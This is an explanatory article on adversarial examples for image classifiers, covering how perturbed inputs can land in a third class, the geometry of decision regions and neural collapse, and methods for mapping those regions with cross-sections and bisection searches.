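# Decision regions and adversarial examples: how a perturbed input can land in a third class

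## What are decision regions, and when has an input reached a third class?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or frog. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, although a person would still see the same thing. They called such inputs adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces earlier cases to work on spam filters in 2004. Most researchers since then have asked whether an attacker can force a mistake at all, not which mistake results. For example, an attacker may alter a picture of a cat so that it will pass for a dog, but the classifier may label it a frog, a third class.

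### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for each input x, the logits z₁ to zₖ. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier picks the class with the largest pᵢ (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class picked is also the one with the highest logit.

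For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the classifier labels the photograph "cat".

The photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small images in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph is a point in an input space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier labels every point in that space, including the vast majority that look like static. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier as a partition of input space into decision regions, each of which is the set of all inputs that get the same label.

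Regions meet at boundaries. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. There is a catch once a classifier has three classes. Part of the set where cat and dog tie can lie in places where frog outscores them both, and someone who steps across the tie there gets "frog" on either side. Only the part where the tied logits are also the two highest separates one label from another, and that part is the decision boundary in the strict sense. (At some points all three logits tie for the highest; these are triple junctions.)

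The class with the second-highest logit is not always the one whose region is closest to the input. The gap between two logits is a margin, and the distance to a tie is roughly the margin divided by how much it shrinks per unit of movement in the direction that shrinks it fastest. In the example, cat leads dog by 2 and frog by 4. If the cat–dog margin shrinks by 1 per unit and the cat–frog margin by 3, the tie with dog is 2 units away and the tie with frog is about 1.33 units away. This calculation is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network.

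### Small changes, with and without a target

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count x′ as an adversarial example if it lies within some small distance ε of a natural input x and the classifier gets it wrong. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) separate three meanings of "wrong": the label differs from the one the classifier gave the clean input, from the true class of the perturbed input, or from the true class of the clean input. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. The last is the natural one for tracking third classes, because it fixes the source class as the correct class of the unperturbed input. It also helps to exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner point out that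 if a model is only 80% accurate, an attacker who may choose the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change the other 20% of images at all.

The two most common measures of distance are L2 and L∞. L2 is straight-line length. L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Limits on the two measures are hard to compare at a glance. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 benchmark limit of 0.5 for the same pictures. Neither measure matches human perception well. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits do not match real threats, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

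In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the label in advance. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) puts the two success conditions side by side. An untargeted attack succeeds when the best score among the wrong classes exceeds the source class's score. A targeted attack succeeds only when the target's score exceeds the best score among *all* other classes. Overtaking the source is necessary, but it isn't enough:

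| Input | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | cat |
| Perturbed photograph A | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 | dog |
| Perturbed photograph B | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | frog |

An attacker who wanted "dog" has succeeded with A and failed with B, although dog beats cat by 1.1 in B.

Targeted attacks also need larger perturbations than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked models on three sets of images at four resolutions and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate. On the most robust model in each setting, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much as untargeted ones, averaged over target classes, and up to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target. Taking the square root gives the ratio in L2 distance, which is about 1.5 to 2 on average and 2.5 at worst. So a perturbation just large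 enough to leave the cat region may fall well short of the dog region. The researchers also prove that this gap vanishes as the number of pixels grows, provided that every region keeps a fixed share of the total volume and no class is packed too densely. But when they measured real image classes, they found them packed densely enough to make guarantees of this kind empty in practice.

### How attackers search

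The workhorse method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Against an L∞ limit it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the clean picture.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss, which gives, for each colour value, the direction that makes the source class less likely. For a targeted attack, use the direction that makes the target more likely.
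3. Move every colour value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, often from several random starts, and keep the best input found.

The random start can determine whether an untargeted search changes the label. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case with a one-dimensional input and three classes, here called cat, dog and frog. Moving the input far enough left changes the label from cat to frog. Moving it right raises the dog score, but never above the cat score within the limit. The untargeted search follows whichever wrong class currently scores higher, so a run that starts on the right moves toward dog and gets stuck at the limit with the label still "cat". With two random starts, the search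 succeeds 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues instead use a separate run for each wrong class, which always works in this case.

Developers also use PGD to defend models. In adversarial training, they attack the model while it learns and adjust its weights so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly. Formally, they look for the weights that minimise the worst loss the attack can find within ε. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under PGD, and Gowal and colleagues later lowered that to 44% with a stronger search at a limit of 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports 75.28% accuracy at the same limit, under a standard battery of attacks, for the most robust model in a public catalogue, which has 93.6% accuracy on clean pictures. But across the catalogue's models for this setting, clean accuracy averages about 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinarily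 trained models with the same or a closely related architecture.

### Landing and crossing

The classifier's answer depends only on the final input it receives. An input *lands* in a region if that final point lies there, whereas a path *crosses* a region if any point along it lies there. People easily confuse the two, partly because readers looking at pictures of decision regions tend to follow a line from the clean input to the perturbed one.

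Fawzi and colleagues took two images with the same label and drew a straight line between them through input space. The line passed through the regions of four other classes, but those classes did not affect either image's label.

An attacker's search also follows a path, usually different from the straight line. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification (2020)* tracks an attack that first moves the input into the target region, then shrinks the perturbation while mostly keeping the input there. Sometimes the input leaves the region for a single iteration, but the result doesn't show this if the attacker returns a later point. A search also moves in jumps, so it can pass over a thin region without testing a point inside it.

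The regions a search crosses affect where it lands in one way, through the stopping rule. Suppose a search for "dog" enters the frog region at step 12 and the dog region at step 20. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label returns an input classified as a frog, while one who stops only at the target returns an input classified as a dog. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped their untargeted attacks at the first misclassification, which is sensible for finding the smallest change that works, but the first wrong region entered is then also the one reported.

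### Three ways to reach a third class

A third class is any class other than the source and the target, so there have to be at least three classes. If the only classes are cat and dog, every picture that leaves the cat region lands in the dog region. *Security Matters (2018)* makes this point about network intrusion detection, where the choice is mostly between two labels, so the target is implied. With ten classes there are eight possible third classes for any source and target, and with a thousand there are 998.

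For an input to reach a third class, the attack must also have a stated target. Photograph B in the table counts as reaching a third class only because the attacker's target was dog. If the attacker had asked only for "anything but cat", frog would have been a success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing (2021)* uses the same set-up with classes A, B and C, where an untargeted attack on an input from A succeeds equally if the input lands in B or C.

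In the simplest case, an attacker tries to make a single model label a cat picture "dog", but the search ends with an input in the frog region. The usual statistics don't distinguish this outcome from others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for instance, count a targeted attack as successful only if the input ends in the target region, so a picture still labelled "cat" and one now labelled "frog" both count as failures. An untargeted success rate counts both "frog" and "dog" as successes.

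An input can also land in a third class when the attacker crafts it on one model and uses it against another. In the usual procedure, as NIST describes it, the attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate, model, attacks it, and submits the result to the victim model. The two models have different decision regions, so the surrogate may classify the same input as a dog and the victim may classify it as a frog. Even an untargeted attack can then have a reference class, the surrogate's wrong label, and researchers check whether the victim makes the same mistake or a different one. For targeted attacks, *Logit Margin Matters (2023)* stresses that the input must be close to the target class and far from both the true class and the other classes. One popular loss function also raises the logits of those other classes when the attack runs for longer.

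Finally, something may disturb the input after the attack has worked, such as compression, a camera or added noise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning (2019)* explains that Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the target's logit must lead the runner-up before the search stops. At zero, any slight further change may undo the result. The input may then land in a third class instead of returning to its original one. In photograph A, dog leads with 4.1, followed by frog at 3.4 and cat at 2.0. Suppose a disturbance only moves score from dog to cat. Dog falls below frog after a shift of more than 0.7, but cat does not overtake frog until the shift exceeds 1.4. A disturbance of 1.0 therefore lands the picture in the frog region, while one of 1.5 takes it through that region and back to cat.

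## Where do clean and adversarial inputs land in the output space?

A classifier's decision regions have their simplest shape at the output. Cat wins wherever the cat logit is at least as large as each of the others, so with K classes its region in logit space is the set of points that satisfy K − 1 inequalities such as z(cat) − z(dog) ≥ 0. Each inequality cuts the space in two along a flat surface. The region is a cone, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps the same class on top. It is also convex, which means that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. (If cat beats dog at both ends of the line, it beats dog at every mixture of the two ends.)

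Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predicted label or the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 105, 103 and 101 give the same label as 5, 3 and 1, and the same probabilities, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. Only the differences between logits matter, so a three-class classifier's output space is effectively two-dimensional, and its decision regions can be drawn in a plane. The regions are three 120-degree wedges that meet at a point called the triple junction, and each wedge shares one edge with each of the others.

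A straight line from the cat wedge to the dog wedge passes through the frog wedge if the frog logit is the largest at the point where the cat and dog logits tie. With logits in the order cat, dog, frog, the line from (5, 1, 0) to (1, 5, 0) reaches the tie at (3, 3, 0), where the frog logit is well below the other two. The line from (5, 1, 4) to (1, 5, 4) reaches it at (3, 3, 4), which is in the frog wedge. A line can also cross the dog wedge on its way to the frog wedge. The logits of the cat photograph went from (5, 3, 1) to (2, 3.1, 3.4) when an attacker aimed for "dog" and got "frog". The straight line between those two points enters the dog wedge about 65% of the way along and leaves it for the frog wedge at about 87%.

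The layer just before the output has nearly the same geometry. A typical network turns an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector h. The last layer then computes each logit as zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight vector for class i and bᵢ is the bias, a constant. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) uses this formula to write the boundaries between classes in feature space as flat surfaces. The regions are also convex, but they are cones from the origin only if the biases are equal.

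All the bending therefore happens earlier, between the pixels and the features. A region in input space consists of every image whose features fall inside one of these flat-sided regions, and the network can give that set a complicated, curved shape. Fawzi and colleagues' straight line between two images with the same label passed through four other classes. A straight line between two points with the same label in logit space cannot do this, so the network must have bent the line on the way to the output.

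### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, looked at where ordinary images fall within these regions. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven sets of images, and continued long after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. Late in training, the features of all the training images in a class converged on the class mean. The class means became equally far from their common centre and spread out around it at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). The means form the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For ten classes, the simplex has nine dimensions, and its corners are 96.4 degrees apart when measured from the centre.

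The last layer's weight vectors also lined up with the class means, so the network came to pick the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named the whole pattern neural collapse. They pointed out that in the limit all the decision regions have the same shape and size, so every pair of classes is equally easy to confuse. A perturbed input would then be no more likely to land in one third class than another.

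Real networks fall short of perfect collapse, under which an image would be equally far from its boundaries with all the other classes. Yousefzadeh computed these distances for the first CIFAR-10 test image, a cat, in a 20-layer network with 64 features trained on that dataset. The distances can be computed exactly because the regions are convex. The boundary with bird was nearest at 2.546, followed by dog at 2.629 and frog at 2.711, and the boundary with truck was farthest at 3.849.

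Part of the reason is that the pattern holds on training images but fails on test images, as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. It also depends on how the developer trains the network. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,900 training runs on small networks and found collapse with the optimisers SGD and Adam but not with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The difference lies in weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step. Adam includes the shrinkage in the gradient, whereas AdamW applies it separately. One of their measures, based on the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, must reach zero for collapse to occur. In a typical comparison, it ended at 0.0002 with SGD and at 5.33 with AdamW, which was higher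 than where it started.

Theory partly explains why collapse happens. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved for a three-layer network that wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, there is almost no variation within each class. This explains why each class gathers at one point, but not why the angles between classes are equal.

### Is there a third class on the way?

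The ideal case is still useful, because it shows what a straight path from one class to another would meet. Take ten classes, class means of length 1, weight vectors equal to the class means, and equal biases, which can be set to zero. At the cat mean, the cat logit is 1 and every other logit is −1/9, or −0.111. Now move in a straight line through feature space to the dog mean:

| Share of the way | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight |
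|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| 25% | 0.722 | 0.167 | −0.111 |
| 50% | 0.444 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| 75% | 0.167 | 0.722 | −0.111 |
| 100% | −0.111 | 1.000 | −0.111 |

At the midpoint of the straight path from cat to dog, the cat and dog logits are both 0.444, the average of 1 and −0.111. The other eight logits stay constant along the path because each of those classes makes the same angle with cat as with dog. The path therefore passes from the cat region to the dog region without entering a third. To reach a third class, it would have to deviate sideways by at least 0.43, more than a quarter of its total length of 1.49.

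Ten classes can all be equally far apart only if the network has at least nine features, because a regular simplex with ten corners needs nine dimensions. With only two features, the best a network can do is space the classes evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. A straight path from the first class to the third then crosses the second class's region. At the midpoint, the second class has a logit of 0.81, while the first and third each have 0.65.

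Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, worked out which arrangement of classes gives the lowest loss when there are at least two more classes than features but no more than twice as many. Their model leaves out biases and fixes all vectors at length 1. In that arrangement, the classes split into small groups at right angles to one another, and a group of two consists of two exactly opposite points. ResNet-18, a standard network, falls in this range when it uses 512 features to sort ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into 1,000 classes. The paper's formula gives 1,000 − 512 = 488 groups, and since every group has at least two members, at least 464 must be opposite pairs. Halfway between two opposite classes, every logit is zero. The path between them passes through this point, where all 1,000 regions meet. It doesn't cross a third region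 there, but the slightest sideways shift can put it in any of them.

Most pairs of classes in such a network are not opposite, and for pairs at right angles, again no third class wins at the midpoint. Still, there is experimental support for the idea that when features are scarce, an attack also affects the logits of other classes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and attacked them. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation raised or lowered the logit of every uninvolved class. They compared this with a prediction from the last layer's weights alone, wₖ·(w_target − w_source) for class k. Under ideal collapse, the prediction is zero for every third class, as in the table.

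On CIFAR-10, the two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two features and 0.16 when it had ten. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the ship logit and lowered the horse logit. The 0.89 correlation came from networks that were poor classifiers, with 59% accuracy against 89% for the ten-feature networks. But Stevinson and colleagues saw the same trend without a narrow layer. As stronger weight decay reduced the features' effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation shows which third-class logits an attack moves, but it doesn't measure whether any of them overtakes the target logit.

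The calculation also assumes a straight path through feature space, but an attacker changes pixels. When Yousefzadeh moved in a straight line through pixel space from one cat picture to another, the corresponding features followed a highly curved path. Small edits can also move the features a long way. In a test picture of a bird between parallel wires, removing the wires shifted the features by 5.21, about twice the distance from the cat picture to its nearest boundary. If a path from cat to dog bends or jumps this much, it could easily enter a third region.

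*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacking an adversarial input a second time to push it back into its original class. In one case the input ended up in a third class, whose region appeared in a t-SNE plot to lie between the wrong class and the original one. The plot is weak evidence of how the regions are actually arranged, because t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two.

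### The leap to another corner

Papyan and colleagues thought that collapse made networks more robust. They measured the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the label, as a fraction of the image's length, and found that it grew by a median of 0.025 between the point where training errors vanished and the end of training. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what a standard attack does to the collapsed features. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training lasted 400 passes through the data, well past the point of zero training error.

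The main attack was PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255, using ten steps for the CIFAR images and five for the larger ImageNette ones. Other experiments used L2 limits of about 0.5 for CIFAR and 6 for ImageNette. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added for comparison, barely disturbed the simplex, whereas the attack reduced accuracy to zero and destroyed the pattern. When the researchers grouped the attacked images by true class, the features neither clustered nor formed equal angles.

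Grouping the adversarial images by their new labels restored most of the pattern. In the untargeted attacks, the average feature vector of the images now labeled "dog" pointed in almost the same direction as the average for real dogs. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. An untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true class, so the features could have ended up between several wrong classes instead. But some classes received many more of the adversarial images than others.

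To remove that imbalance, Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next one on the list, and the last towards the first. Every attack on these ordinarily trained networks succeeded, so none ended in a third class. The averages for the attacked images again formed equal angles and lined up with the averages for the target classes. But their lengths differed, and the individual images were more scattered around them than clean images are around their own averages. The leap to the target's corner of the simplex therefore describes the average direction well, but is a looser description of where any single image lands. These averages also don't show how many images ended up close to a third class.

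When networks were adversarially trained until they labelled both the clean and the attacked training images correctly, each set formed a simplex, and the two simplices coincided. Attacked cat images now sat around the cat corner, though more loosely than clean ones. This geometry seems to explain robustness, and some developers have tried to build on it. *3D-ANC* (2025), for example, describes a defence based on neural collapse for classifiers of 3D point clouds.

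Two other results of Su and colleagues count against that explanation. They trained networks with TRADES, a defence that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version. TRADES also makes networks robust, but it led to no collapse, even after both parts of its loss had fallen almost to zero. The adversarially trained networks classified less than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the features of those images no longer formed a simplex. The matching simplices therefore reflect how a network fits its training data, and an attack can still move a new image into another class.

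The attack's effect also grows from layer to layer inside the network. Su and colleagues turned each layer of an ordinarily trained network into a simple classifier that assigns an image to the nearest class average at that layer. Early layers still classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, including test images, although the full network got none of them right. In those layers, the attacked images clustered about as well as the clean ones. This doesn't make early layers a good defence, because the attack was designed to fool the final output, and one aimed at the early-layer classifier might succeed far more often.

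### Just over the boundary, or far beyond it

Yousefzadeh found that adversarial images lie close to decision boundaries rather than at the corners of a simplex. The features of one test image were 2.494 away from the nearest boundary, while those of its adversarial version, which the network labelled "airplane", were 0.0001 away. The adversarial version of every test image was closer to a boundary than any genuine image in the dataset, so a threshold on that distance was enough to detect all the adversarial images.

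The two results probably differ because the attacks stop at different points. DeepFool, one of the methods Yousefzadeh discusses, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it stops just past the boundary. Su and colleagues ran PGD for all its steps even if the label had already changed, so it could move deep into the new region. Yousefzadeh concedes that an attacker may be able to design adversarial images far from the boundaries, which the threshold would not detect.

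The stopping point also affects which class comes second. In the ideal ten-class case, an input that has only just crossed from cat to dog has logits of about 0.444 for both, so cat is the runner-up and the other classes trail by 0.556. An input at the dog corner has a logit of 1 for dog and −0.111 for every other class, so cat is tied with the other eight and is no closer to the input than they are.

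Attacks designed to be convincing can go further still. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* studies networks that represent each class as a cloud around a centre and assign an image to the nearest centre. The regions are again flat-sided cells. To draw them, the researchers confined ten ImageNet classes to a plane and traced Carlini and Wagner's attack across it. A setting called κ determines how large a lead over the runner-up the attack requires. Once the image has that lead, the attack stops pushing it to change class and begins a second stage, in which it only shrinks the perturbation.

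With a small κ, the attack can stop close to the boundary. With an unlimited κ, it keeps pushing the image outwards, past the target's centre, because confidence depends on how much farther away the other centres are. The target's lead over another class is half the difference between the image's squared distances to the two centres, and this lead grows without limit as the image moves away from the other class's centre. The most confident adversarial images therefore lie well outside the area where real images of the target class fall.

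Such confidence takes a much larger change to the image. On a standard ResNet-50, raising κ from 0.01 to unlimited increased the network's average confidence in the wrong label from 67% to 100%, and the average perturbation from 0.008 to 0.056 on the researchers' per-pixel measure. On the generative classifier that put the most weight on modelling the images, the perturbation grew from 0.016 to 0.180, large enough for a person to see clearly. But that network was already 100% confident in the wrong label at a κ of 0.01. Shrinking the perturbation in the second stage moved the image deeper into the target's region, so even an attack that requires only the smallest margin may not end up near a boundary.

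## How can a classifier's decision regions be mapped?

A classifier's decision regions have straight boundaries in output space, so they are easy to draw from the logits. But an attacker changes pixels, and the regions in input space have no such simple shape. There are also too many possible inputs to check them all. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image had only two possible settings, there would be 2³⁰⁷² images, a number with 925 digits. Researchers therefore map a small part of input space, usually a line or a plane, or project a sample of images into two dimensions, which introduces some distortion.

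### Cross-sections

A cross-section is a flat slice of input space, coloured by predicted class. These are the steps for drawing one around an image x:

1. Choose two directions, a and b. Each is a list of changes to the pixel values.
2. Make them perpendicular by subtracting from b the part that points along a, which leaves b′ = b − [(a·b)/(a·a)]a. Then scale a and b′ to length 1.
3. Lay a grid over the plane. The grid point (u, v) represents the image x + ua + vb′.
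4. Run the classifier on the image at every grid point, and colour the point by the predicted class.
5. Shade every point where some pixel value has gone below zero or above the maximum, because no picture can contain such a value.

The second step keeps the map to scale. If a and b were only 30 degrees apart, a plot with ordinary axes would draw them 90 degrees apart, and distances on the page would not match distances in input space. With perpendicular axes of length 1, a centimetre on the page represents the same L2 distance in every direction.

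Much of the decision boundary near an image may lie outside the valid pixel range. Paiton and colleagues, whose 2026 cross-sections include the shading, also looked for the boundary in random combinations of adversarial directions around test images. They kept only the boundary points that were valid images, which left at least 40% of the directions for an ordinarily trained network and at least 60% for an adversarially trained one. A researcher could instead clip the values back into range, but the slice would then no longer be flat.

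The chosen directions largely determine what the picture looks like. The classifier's scores change fastest along the gradient of the loss, so a boundary usually appears close to the image in that direction. The boundary appears much farther away along a random direction, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical cosine between the two is about 1/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, so a step of 1,000 units in a random direction moves the image only about 2.6 units along the gradient. A slice through two random directions can therefore make a fragile classifier look very robust.

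Paiton and colleagues chose their directions to avoid this. One axis is an adversarial direction, and the plane also contains the farthest boundary point they found between such directions. The map therefore shows where the region bulges outwards as well as a place where its edge is near. A third option is to point the axes at other real images, which shows the space between classes.

### One fish, five networks

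Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) published the best-known early cross-sections in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Their plane passed through an ImageNet photograph of an anemone fish, with the gradient direction of VGG-16, a convolutional network, as the horizontal axis and a random perpendicular direction as the vertical axis. They coloured this plane by predicted class for each of five networks that sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

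Of the 1,000 labels, the plane contained only 9 for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why attacks that take a single step along the gradient hardly ever reach a chosen target, even on the network that supplied the gradient. Such an attack can only reach points on one line, and that line probably doesn't enter the target region.

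VGG-16's map contained nine wrong labels, so if an attacker picked a target at random from the 999 wrong classes, there would be a 0.9% chance that the target appeared anywhere in the plane. In the other 99.1% of cases, every point outside the fish region would lie in a third class, neither fish nor the target.

In all five maps, the correct label covered only a central area, and the five outlines matched closely when Liu and colleagues laid them over one another. The area was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. It was narrow on both sides, even though moving backwards along the gradient might be expected to make the fish more recognisable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to curvature: the gradient turns as the image changes, so the original direction soon stops helping. Moving along VGG-16's gradient also quickly caused the other four networks to misclassify the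 image, even though the five networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another and this direction was therefore far from the steepest for the other four.

Just outside the fish region, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, even the ResNets gave different labels to the same point. VGG-16's fish region also had a small hole where the network gave a wrong label. The other four networks had no such hole, so an adversarial image inside it would fool only VGG-16.

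A second plane contained a successful targeted attack. Liu and colleagues had built one perturbation to fool every network except ResNet-101, and they used the direction from the fish to that adversarial image as one axis. The target regions of the four attacked networks overlapped well. ResNet-101's target region had almost the same centre but a much smaller area, so an image could be well inside the target regions of the other four networks and just outside ResNet-101's.

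These results come from one photograph, and the number of labels depends on how far the plane extends. A photograph of another fish might well produce different counts.

A single plane also has limits that more photographs wouldn't fix. If a patch of the plane is coloured "frog", there is a frog region there. If no frog patch appears, a frog region may still lie just off the plane or between two grid points. The shortest distance to a boundary within the plane is only an upper limit on the shortest distance in input space. Separate patches of one colour may also be parts of a single region that connect outside the plane.

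The hole in VGG-16's map is ambiguous for the same reason. It could be a closed bubble, or it could be the tip of a large outside region that pokes through the plane. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that isn't limited to flat slices. It builds a patch of interpolated images to span a closed loop inside one class, then checks whether all the sampled images in the patch keep the label. For every loop tested on the pretrained classifiers, the method found a patch whose sampled images all did. So a region with a hole in a flat slice can still be simply connected, because another surface may span the loop around the hole without leaving the region. But the check has a finite resolution, so it could miss a wrong label between two samples.

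Planes are well suited to finding triple junctions, the points where three classes tie. For cat, dog and frog to tie, two equations must hold at once (cat's score equals dog's, and dog's equals frog's). A plane has two coordinates, so the solutions are normally isolated points, which appear on the map where three colours meet. A line has only one coordinate, so it will normally miss every triple junction.

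### Planes through three photographs

Mapping a plane through three photographs lets a researcher choose which classes to look between. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took three random CIFAR-10 images. They used the differences between the first image and each of the other two as directions, and made these perpendicular. Their map covered the triangle between the images and a margin of about 10% around it.

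Researchers trained seven network designs three times each, from different random starting weights, and mapped each network's decision regions on a plane through three photographs: an airplane, a frog and a bird. The convolutional networks produced similar maps. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two designs that cut an image into patches, consistently had an "automobile" region in the plane, although none of the photographs showed a car. An image moving between the photographs could therefore land in a class that none of them belongs to.

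Somepalli and colleagues attribute such differences to the design of the networks. That may be right, but the networks also differed widely in accuracy. In their main comparison of training methods, the vision transformer classified about 75% of test images correctly, the MLP-Mixer 82%, and ResNet-18 95%. The extra region might be partly due to a weaker classifier.

To go beyond single pictures, they defined a reproducibility score, the share of grid points where two networks predict the same class. They estimated it from 500 planes with 2,500 points each, or 1.25 million classifications per network. With standard training, two runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 83.7% of points, two vision transformers on 75.1% and two MLP-Mixers on 66.5%. Even the pair that agreed most, with the same design and training images, gave different labels to about one point in six.

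They also counted the connected patches of colour in each plane and averaged the count over 1,000 planes. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the count rose sharply for networks just wide enough to fit most of their training data, and fell again for wider ones. This score is useful for comparing networks, but it can overcount regions because patches that look separate on a plane may be connected outside it.

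The method covers CIFAR-10 well because its ten classes form only 120 possible triples, but ImageNet's thousand classes form about 166 million. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) raises this as an objection to using the score on ImageNet, and finds the score unreliable when it is computed from only a few planes.

Somepalli and colleagues tested random points instead of photographs by shuffling the pixels of their images, and the maps were smooth and nearly featureless. With completely random pixels, a DenseNet labelled everything "bird", and the vision transformer used only "frog" and "automobile". The researchers also proved that any network whose output changes slowly enough, relative to the number of pixels, is nearly constant over most of input space. Typical points in that space are images that look like static, and the boundaries that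 matter to an attacker lie in the small part near real images.

### Searching along a line

Mapping decision regions along a line takes less computation than mapping them across a plane. A researcher can start at an image, move in one direction by small steps and record the classifier's label at each step. This detects every region that is at least one step wide along the line, in the order the line crosses them.

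Bisection is a much faster way to find a single boundary point. It starts with two images that have different labels, tests the midpoint between them, and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels. Twenty rounds shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length. Stepping along the line to the same precision would take about a million tests.

The speed has a price, because bisection never looks at the discarded halves. Suppose a line runs from a cat picture at 0 to a dog picture at 1, with these labels along the way:

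| Position on the line | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | cat |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | frog |
| 0.45 to 0.70 | cat |
| 0.70 to 1 | dog |

The first midpoint, 0.5, is a cat, so the search discards everything to its left. The next midpoints are 0.75 (dog), 0.625 (cat) and 0.6875 (cat), and the search closes in on the boundary at 0.70. That boundary is real, but the search has missed the frog region and the boundary nearest to the cat picture, which is less than half as far from it as the one at 0.70. Checking the line in steps of 0.1 would have found the frog region at 0.4.

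If a midpoint falls in a third class, the result depends on the search rule. Suppose the labels are cat up to 0.4, frog up to 0.6 and dog beyond. The first midpoint, at 0.5, is labeled frog. A search that tests whether the midpoint is still labeled cat goes left and ends at the cat–frog boundary, while one that tests whether it is labeled dog yet goes right and ends at the frog–dog boundary. Either search could return a "boundary between the two images" without indicating that a third class lies between them.

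*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that most lines between pairs of images crossed the boundary once, though repeated crossings were more frequent among test images than among training images. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) describes straight paths between dissimilar images of the same class that leave the class and return to it, as Fawzi and colleagues' line did. A bisection search that compares only the ends of such a path misses these crossings because both ends have the same label.

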